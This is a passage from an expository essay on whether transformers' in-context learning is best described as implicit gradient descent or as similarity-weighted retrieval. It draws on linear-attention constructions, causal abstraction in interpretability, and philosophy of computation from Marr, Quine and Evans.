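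Their proof uses the fact that if an update $(g_1, g_2)$ is the gradient of one smooth function of two parameters, the derivative of $g_1$ with respect to the second parameter equals the derivative of $g_2$ with respect to the first. In their example the two derivatives differ at every setting of the parameters. The linear losses above avoid this requirement only because each step has a new loss.

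### When a real loss appears

Dherin and colleagues also work out a case with an ordinary loss. They use linear attention on input–answer pairs and reduce the feed-forward network to a single row, $W = (w_0, -1)$. With suitable keys, queries and values, their general formula gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \big(w_0 - \eta\,\nabla L(w_0)\big) \cdot x_\star$$

where $L$ is the squared error on the examples. This is the same gradient step as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, except that the feed-forward layer computes the errors instead of the value matrix. Every gradient is taken at $w_0$, so the whole prompt produces one step, however many examples it contains. The loss depends only on the examples and the rule, and anyone could write it down before running the model. But the result comes from the special choice of weights, and the general theorem adds nothing to it.

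For softmax attention, they rely on an experiment in which they trained a one-layer transformer on linear rules with two coordinates, then compared the implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning the same matrix on the same examples. The implicit changes and fine-tuning reduced the test error in similar ways and moved the weights in similar directions. This result could have come out differently, so it is better evidence than the equivalence itself. But some similarity was inevitable, as it was in Dai and colleagues' comparison of prompting with fine-tuning.

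### In-context learning as a policy gradient

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts at a task, each with a score, and ask for a better one. They compare this with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Their construction uses one layer of linear attention in which the score $r_i$ serves as the attention weight and the attempt's vector $y_i$ as the value:

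$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\, y_i$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, the vector that a matrix turns into output probabilities. The update exactly equals a REINFORCE step if that matrix is the identity and the mean has been subtracted from the scores. Even then, the gradient is with respect to $h$, not the model's weights. Outside these conditions, Kaneko and Baldwin call the correspondence a "structural analogy".

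Subtracting the mean changes the direction in which the layer moves $h$. With raw scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the layer moves $h$ towards both attempts. Subtracting the mean changes the scores to 0.2 and −0.2, so the layer moves $h$ towards the first attempt and away from the second.

Their experiments used raw scores and ordinary language models, so they test the analogy and not the exact result. In five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, attempts with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74. The prompts listed attempts from lowest to highest score, so a preference for recent text could produce the same correlation. Shuffling the scores removed the correlation, but it would do so even if only position mattered. Omitting the scores is a more useful control. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, this reduced the correlation from about 0.6 to 0.06,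 which counts against a position effect if the order of the attempts stayed the same.

Kaneko and Baldwin also halved the output of the attention heads that tracked scores. This weakened the correlation by 31 to 42%, compared with at most 4% for random heads, which is good evidence that the score-tracking heads help the models use the scores.

The evidence for REINFORCE in particular is weaker. The changes in probability had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with those from one real REINFORCE step, but any method that favours high scores would produce some similarity. The construction also predicts that each attempt's effect shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The experimental results roughly matched this, but a score-weighted average of the attempts would behave similarly.

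### Tests that could fail

These cases suggest four tests for a gradient-descent description. Researchers should be able to state the loss in advance and use one update rule for all prompts. The updates should produce a state that works for new test inputs, and the description should lead to predictions that could turn out wrong.

| Test | One layer of linear attention on linear rules | General theorem |
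|---|---|---|
| Loss stated in advance | Squared error on the examples | A new loss for each token, based on the attention outputs |
| One rule for all prompts | Same starting rule and learning rate | Same formula, but it needs the attention output for the full prompt |
| State works for new test inputs | Yes | No |
| Predictions that could fail | Learning rate, effect of noise, errors on unfamiliar prompts | None |

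One layer of linear attention passes this test. However, when the initial weights are zero, its update matches a gradient descent step on either the squared error or the inner-product loss.

The layer does best on the last test. For standard normal inputs with $d$ coordinates, standard normal coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Mahankali and colleagues' formula for the best learning rate works out, for the error averaged over $N$ examples, as

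$$\eta = \frac{N}{N + d + 1 + \sigma^2}$$

If the gradient descent account is right, a layer trained with 10 examples and 10 coordinates should have a learning rate of 0.48 without noise and 0.32 with a noise variance of 10, though training could have produced something else. The account also correctly predicts how von Oswald and colleagues' trained layers failed on inputs outside the training range. The order of the examples is a less useful test here, because linear attention without positional information ignores order whatever its weights.

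No such result could count against the general theorem. Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network and found that the implicit weight changes no longer converged as the prompt grew. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the theorem holds for both networks, so it can't by itself explain why one learns better than the other. The weight changes only re-express a difference in the two layers' outputs.

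The theorem becomes more informative when a single weight change must work for many test inputs. Dherin and colleagues find one by least squares, choosing the matrix that best reproduces the separate changes for a sample of test inputs. In the running example, fitting to $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$ recovers the coefficients $(2.5, 1.5)$ exactly. With softmax attention, there is generally no perfect fit, so how well the change transfers is an empirical question.

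Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried this on the same small Gemma model, mostly with prompts that give an instruction:

| Task | With the prompt | With one fixed weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

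Accuracy on the invented facts fell much further when the questions were formatted differently from those used for fitting. A fixed change can therefore replace some prompts almost completely and others only in part. But Mazzawi and colleagues found this change by first running the model with the prompt on a set of sample inputs, so its success doesn't show that the model forms such a reusable state during a single forward pass.

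## Is one of the two descriptions the right one?

For a single layer of linear attention, neither description is probably more correct than the other. For a particular program that runs the layer, and for deeper networks, one description is often the right one, and researchers can look for it in the intermediate steps. The question seems harder than it is because two descriptions can agree in different ways.

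Two methods can compute the same function by different steps. One person can add the numbers from 1 to 100 in order while another multiplies 50 by 101, and both get 5,050. Similarly, gradient descent and Newton's method produce different intermediate results even if both run until they reach the same least-squares solution.

Two methods can also compute different functions that agree on the inputs tested. In the earlier example of 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the linear rule and kernel smoothing make the same prediction at an input of 1.5 but very different predictions at 4, so testing at 4 would distinguish them.

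The two descriptions are equally right only when they describe the same steps in different words. For example, evaluating one step of functional gradient descent from zero at the test input takes the same multiplications and additions as computing a similarity-weighted sum, so neither is a more correct description of what the layer does.

An ordinary gradient step computes the coefficients $w$ first, whereas the weighted sum starts with similarity scores. But the trained weights don't determine the order of multiplication, so the order depends on the program that runs the layer.

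### Levels, steps and rules

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long asked when a system follows one procedure instead of another that gives the same results. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. For example, a cash register adds numbers, but it could do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or transistors.

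Akyürek and colleagues organised their experiments by Marr's levels, assigning comparisons of predictions to the computational level and the search for intermediate quantities to the algorithmic level. On this division, the close match with least squares is evidence about which function the model computes, not about how it computes it. Their wording blurs this distinction a little, since they describe the computational part as identifying the kind of algorithm the model implements.

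Marr's levels are not enough by themselves to decide between learning and retrieval. At the computational level, the two descriptions of a linear attention layer specify the same function, but one could still explain better than the other why that function suits the task. When the rule is linear and the answers are noisy, the usual justification for ridge regression is about fitting, because it has the lowest expected error. When the function is merely smooth, the justification for a softmax head is about similarity, because nearby inputs have nearby answers.

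Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent only if they also run the same algorithm, built from the same fixed set of basic operations, which he called the functional architecture. One kind of evidence for strong equivalence is that the time the two systems take varies with the problem in the same way.

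We could distinguish two programs for linear attention by timing them. With 40 examples of 8 coordinates each, a program that scores the examples needs 360 multiplications for each new test input, while a program that already has $w$ needs 8. But this difference is again a fact about the program. If we treat a whole attention layer as one basic operation, the order of multiplication inside it no longer matters to the comparison. Strong equivalence then applies only to the sequence of layers, about which gradient descent and rival accounts do differ.

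The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised the same problem for grammar. He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first system, boys in another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems correctly describe how all the boys speak, but each guides only the boys who learned it. In Quine's strict sense, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

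By that standard, both descriptions fit a linear attention layer without guiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes a similar point about cyclists, whose movements obey complicated equations they need not know.

Quine criticized Noam Chomsky's view that speakers unconsciously follow one grammar even when another would produce the same sentences. In one of his examples, one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, another divides it into A and BC, and the question is which division is the speaker's own. The problem with attention has the same form. Linear attention multiplies values, keys and a query vector, and a program can first combine either the values with the keys or the keys with the query vector.

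Quine asks for evidence beyond the sentences that speakers accept, such as a tendency to make certain transformations and not others, but he doesn't say that the question is meaningless. He also notes that the question matters only if both systems are reasonably simple, since otherwise we could choose the simpler one. Both ways of computing linear attention are a single line of algebra, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. Asking the speakers doesn't help either, because we first need to know what would make their answer correct. The same objection applies to asking a language model whether it is doing gradient descent.

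### What breaks when part of the layer is damaged?

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1981. He described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 100 meanings as a list of separate facts. Another might know 20 meanings, one for each name and predicate, and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, but Evans argued that they differ in what causes their understanding. In the second speaker, a single state helps cause the understanding of all ten sentences with a given name.

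This difference has observable consequences. If the second speaker forgets what a name means, they lose all ten sentences with that name, whereas the first speaker could lose one and keep the other nine. Given a few sentences with a new name, the second speaker can work out the rest, but the first has to learn each one separately.

Martin Davies developed the proposal in 1987. His "mirror constraint" requires the structure of a theory of meaning to match the causal structure of the speaker's abilities. According to Crispin Wright (1986), the axioms on Evans's view describe a speaker's dispositions, not the contents of the speaker's beliefs. That makes the test easier to apply to attention, since it doesn't require a layer to have beliefs. Wright objected to Evans's account, but *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) argues that Wright's alternative presupposes it.

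We can apply the test to the running example, in which the prompt contains $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, and one gradient step gives $w = (2.5, 1.5)$. The table shows what different kinds of damage do to the predictions:

| Damage | Prediction at (2,1) | Prediction at (0,1) | Prediction at (1,−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| First stored example erased before scoring | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
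| Score between the first example and (2,1) set to zero | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second coefficient of $w$ set to zero | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Losing one score changes one prediction and leaves the others unchanged. No linear rule could give all three predictions in that row, so a program that works only from $w$ can't fail in this way. Losing a coefficient changes the predictions for many test inputs, and losing a single example never has the same effect. The prediction at $(2,1)$ happens to be correct after a coefficient is lost, so a researcher who tested only that input might miss the damage.

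The timing of the damage also matters. Erasing the stored examples has no effect on a program that has already built $w$, but it changes two of the three predictions of a program that scores the examples for each test input.

The test therefore gives a clear result for each program, but it doesn't decide between the two descriptions of the trained layer, because the same weights can run in either program. The causal structure here belongs to the code that someone wrote to run the layer, whereas in Evans's example it belongs to the speaker. Evans's evidence from learning doesn't help either, since adding a new example to the prompt changes both programs' predictions in the same way.

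The test is more useful when layers are stacked. In the gradient descent construction, the second layer uses the leftover answers, $-0.5$ and $-1$, to lower the prediction at $(2,1)$ from 6.5 to 4.5. If a researcher sets the first leftover to zero between the layers, the second layer treats that example as already fitted, and the prediction is 5 instead of 4.5. A network that reached 4.5 in some other way might have no number whose removal had this effect. This difference is in the network's own steps and doesn't depend on how the programmer orders the multiplications inside each layer.

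The second layer still computes a similarity-weighted sum, now of the residuals left by the first layer. The intervention would rule out a single lookup over the original answers, but not a series of lookups over answers that each layer corrects, which is the same as gradient descent.

### One mechanism, more than one computation

Even knowing every cause of a system's behavior may not single out one computation that it performs. Oron Shagrir (2001) described a device that takes two voltages and produces a third. The output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 if both inputs are below 2.5, and in between otherwise. The same physical process computes AND if only voltages above 5 count as "true" and, at the same time, OR if all voltages above 2.5 count as "true".

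Mark Sprevak (2010) made a similar argument with a logic gate. A gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means true, and OR if low voltage means true. Both philosophers concluded that identifying a computation requires saying what the system's states represent.

Linear attention is a similar case. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, if the starting rule always predicts zero, the value stored for the example $(1,0) \to 2$ is $-2$. This is both the answer with its sign reversed and the starting rule's error. The two are equal for every example, so nothing in the layer could show which one the value "really" represents.

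When the starting rule changes to $w_0 = (1,1)$, the stored value is $-1$, which is still the starting rule's error but no longer matches the answer. So what a number represents isn't always a matter of choice, because researchers can vary the conditions and see which quantity the number matches.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to recover coefficients from their trained transformers, but this supports only the first condition.

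### Matching interventions as well as outputs

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make the idea of following an algorithm precise. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The network implements the algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm:

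$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is a change to the network. The function $\omega$ translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating its states gives the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

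In practice, researchers often use interchange interventions, which copy values from a run on one input into a run on another. Take the two-layer stack again, and a second prompt with the same inputs but the answers 0 and 1. After one layer, its leftovers are $-0.5$ and 0. If we insert them into the run on the first prompt, gradient descent predicts

$$6.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(2 \times (-0.5) + 3 \times 0\big) = 6$$

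Any other output would show that the network doesn't use the leftovers as the algorithm requires. This test is much harder to pass than matching 4.5 on the original prompt.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons, so Geiger and colleagues let researchers rotate the space of activations before looking for the variables. In their main example, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two judgements. Earlier work that they describe found no groups of neurons in a trained network that matched these judgements, but a match appeared after the rotation.

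It is hard to decide how much redrawing to allow, and the same question arises for attention. A program that scores examples never computes $w$. But if a researcher changes both stored answers in the running example to 2, the program predicts exactly what the rule $(2,1)$ predicts for every test input. The researcher can therefore control the "rule" indirectly, even though the program has no variable for it. Someone who accepts this kind of control could say that even this program implements a fitted rule.

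### When every algorithm fits

Causal abstraction rules nothing out if researchers may define the variables however they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1988, when he argued that under simple definitions of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. The theorem extends this worry to definitions based on interventions.

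Their experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. They then trained a flexible nonlinear map to align the models with a simple algorithm for the task. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly from the start. Much of the algorithm found this way must therefore have been in the map rather than in the model.

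Linear maps were a better guide because their success tracked the model's accuracy more closely. Testing on new cases also helped, because the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in its training data. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this favours linear maps, but say they can't formally justify the preference.

Geiger and colleagues play down the practical threat because, they say, Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn. That claim fits one algorithm in a smaller experiment, where the match stayed around 50%, but not the near-perfect results for language models. Geiger and colleagues are more convincing when they reply that an abstraction can be true and still explain little. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations, and a map built to fit one set of inputs usually won't.

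Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations even without very flexible maps. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to check every subnetwork. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 in total. They also searched the network for each of two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both.

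These explanations make conflicting claims about what the neurons compute or where, so they differ in more than wording. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This suggests that a richer task allows fewer rival explanations, although in-context regression differs too much from XOR to draw a firm conclusion.

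These results mean that a successful intervention isn't necessarily strong evidence about in-context learning. If researchers use a nonlinear map to change the coefficients inside a transformer like the one Akyürek and colleagues studied, they should also test the map on prompts unlike those it was trained on, and on a network with random weights.

### Does either description deserve priority?

One position is that neither description is more correct than the other. This position is strongest for a single layer of linear attention, where the two descriptions agree for every prompt and every set of weights. Méloux and colleagues mention a comparable situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

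The position does not hold for in-context learning in general. Least squares and nearest neighbours give different answers, as do recalling a rule from training and fitting a new one, so these differences are not just a matter of wording.

A second position is that the description as learning takes priority if the model computes an intermediate fit that affects its output. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize, without that condition, that transformers trained on sequences learn in context by optimizing an implicit loss. They say this mechanism differs significantly from associative memory and from the copying done by induction heads, but they also suggest that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. If so, gradient descent and retrieval differ less sharply than their first claim suggests.

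The condition makes this position more plausible, but the position applies to few models so far. Von Oswald and colleagues' model that applied one layer twice qualifies, because its weights matched those of a known algorithm closely enough for researchers to work out what the first pass leaves for the second. For deeper transformers, the main evidence comes from probes and from matching predictions. The task vectors in language models may not contain a newly fitted rule. With a clear intermediate fit, each layer would still compute a weighted sum, but the model would be doing more than looking up the original answers. Most people who ask whether a model learns probably want to know whether it does this.

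Other people would give priority to retrieval, because attention weights are present in the network. This argument is good when applied to softmax attention, where any exact program has to score every example against the test input. It is weaker for linear attention, where a program can avoid computing these scores. The presence of attention weights also proves little about what a model does with them, since a network with random parameters has them too. Nor do they show what the layer is retrieving, which could be an answer, the error of an earlier prediction or a vector that already depends on the whole prompt.

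If both descriptions are true, which one is better arguably depends on the question. The weighted sum is more useful for finding out which examples produced a prediction. In the running example, the first answer contributes 2 to the prediction of 6.5 and the second contributes 4.5, information that isn't contained in the coefficients $(2.5, 1.5)$. The coefficients are more useful for predicting how the layer will respond to many new test inputs.

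The choice between the descriptions also depends on the number of examples and coordinates. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) links good explanations to compression, which means describing many observations briefly by exploiting regularities. With 1,000 examples and 10 coordinates, a fitted rule is 10 numbers that work for every test input, while the weighted sum needs 1,000 new scores for each input. With 10 examples and 1,000 coordinates, the weighted sum is the shorter description of any single prediction because it needs only 10 scores.

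The right description depends on the question, but some descriptions are wrong whatever the question is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Geiger and colleagues put more weight on the purposes of the person asking. For in-context learning, the two views are compatible. The facts about a model rule out some descriptions, such as nearest neighbours for a model that matches least squares, and we can then choose among the rest according to our purposes. The results of Sutter and colleagues are a reason to decide what counts as a true description before looking for one.

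### Are these models lookup tables?

People who call language models lookup tables usually mean that the models only return what someone else put in. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that fits within a set length of time. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

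The small transformers in the regression experiments can't work by looking up answers in a stored table. In von Oswald and colleagues' main set-up, a prompt contains 10 examples with 10 coordinates each, their 10 answers and a test input, which makes 120 numbers. Even if each number could take only 100 values, there would be $10^{240}$ possible prompts. A single layer of linear attention for this task has four matrices with 121 entries each, or 484 weights. That is too few to store an answer for every prompt, so the layer has to calculate the answers, even if we describe the calculation as retrieval.

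A model that has memorized its training tasks is closer to Block's machine, since it contains the rules before the prompt arrives. But it stores rules rather than answers, so even a model with only two rules can respond to new inputs, and it still has to determine from the examples which rule applies.

Kernel smoothing is closer to a lookup table in another way, because its predictions are averages of the answers in the prompt. The user supplies this table, and the model determines which entries are relevant. How impressive that is depends on how much calculation goes into measuring similarity.

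Language models trained on text are a mixed case. A model that answers "peso" to the earlier prompt about currencies returns a fact it stored in training, but it can't have stored the answer to a prompt of invented functions. Block's argument is a reason not to judge either case by performance alone, since a large enough lookup table could perform just as well. But the argument doesn't justify calling a model a lookup table merely because its output is a weighted sum of stored answers. Ordinary least squares predictions are also weighted sums of stored answers, and a regression line isn't considered a lookup table.
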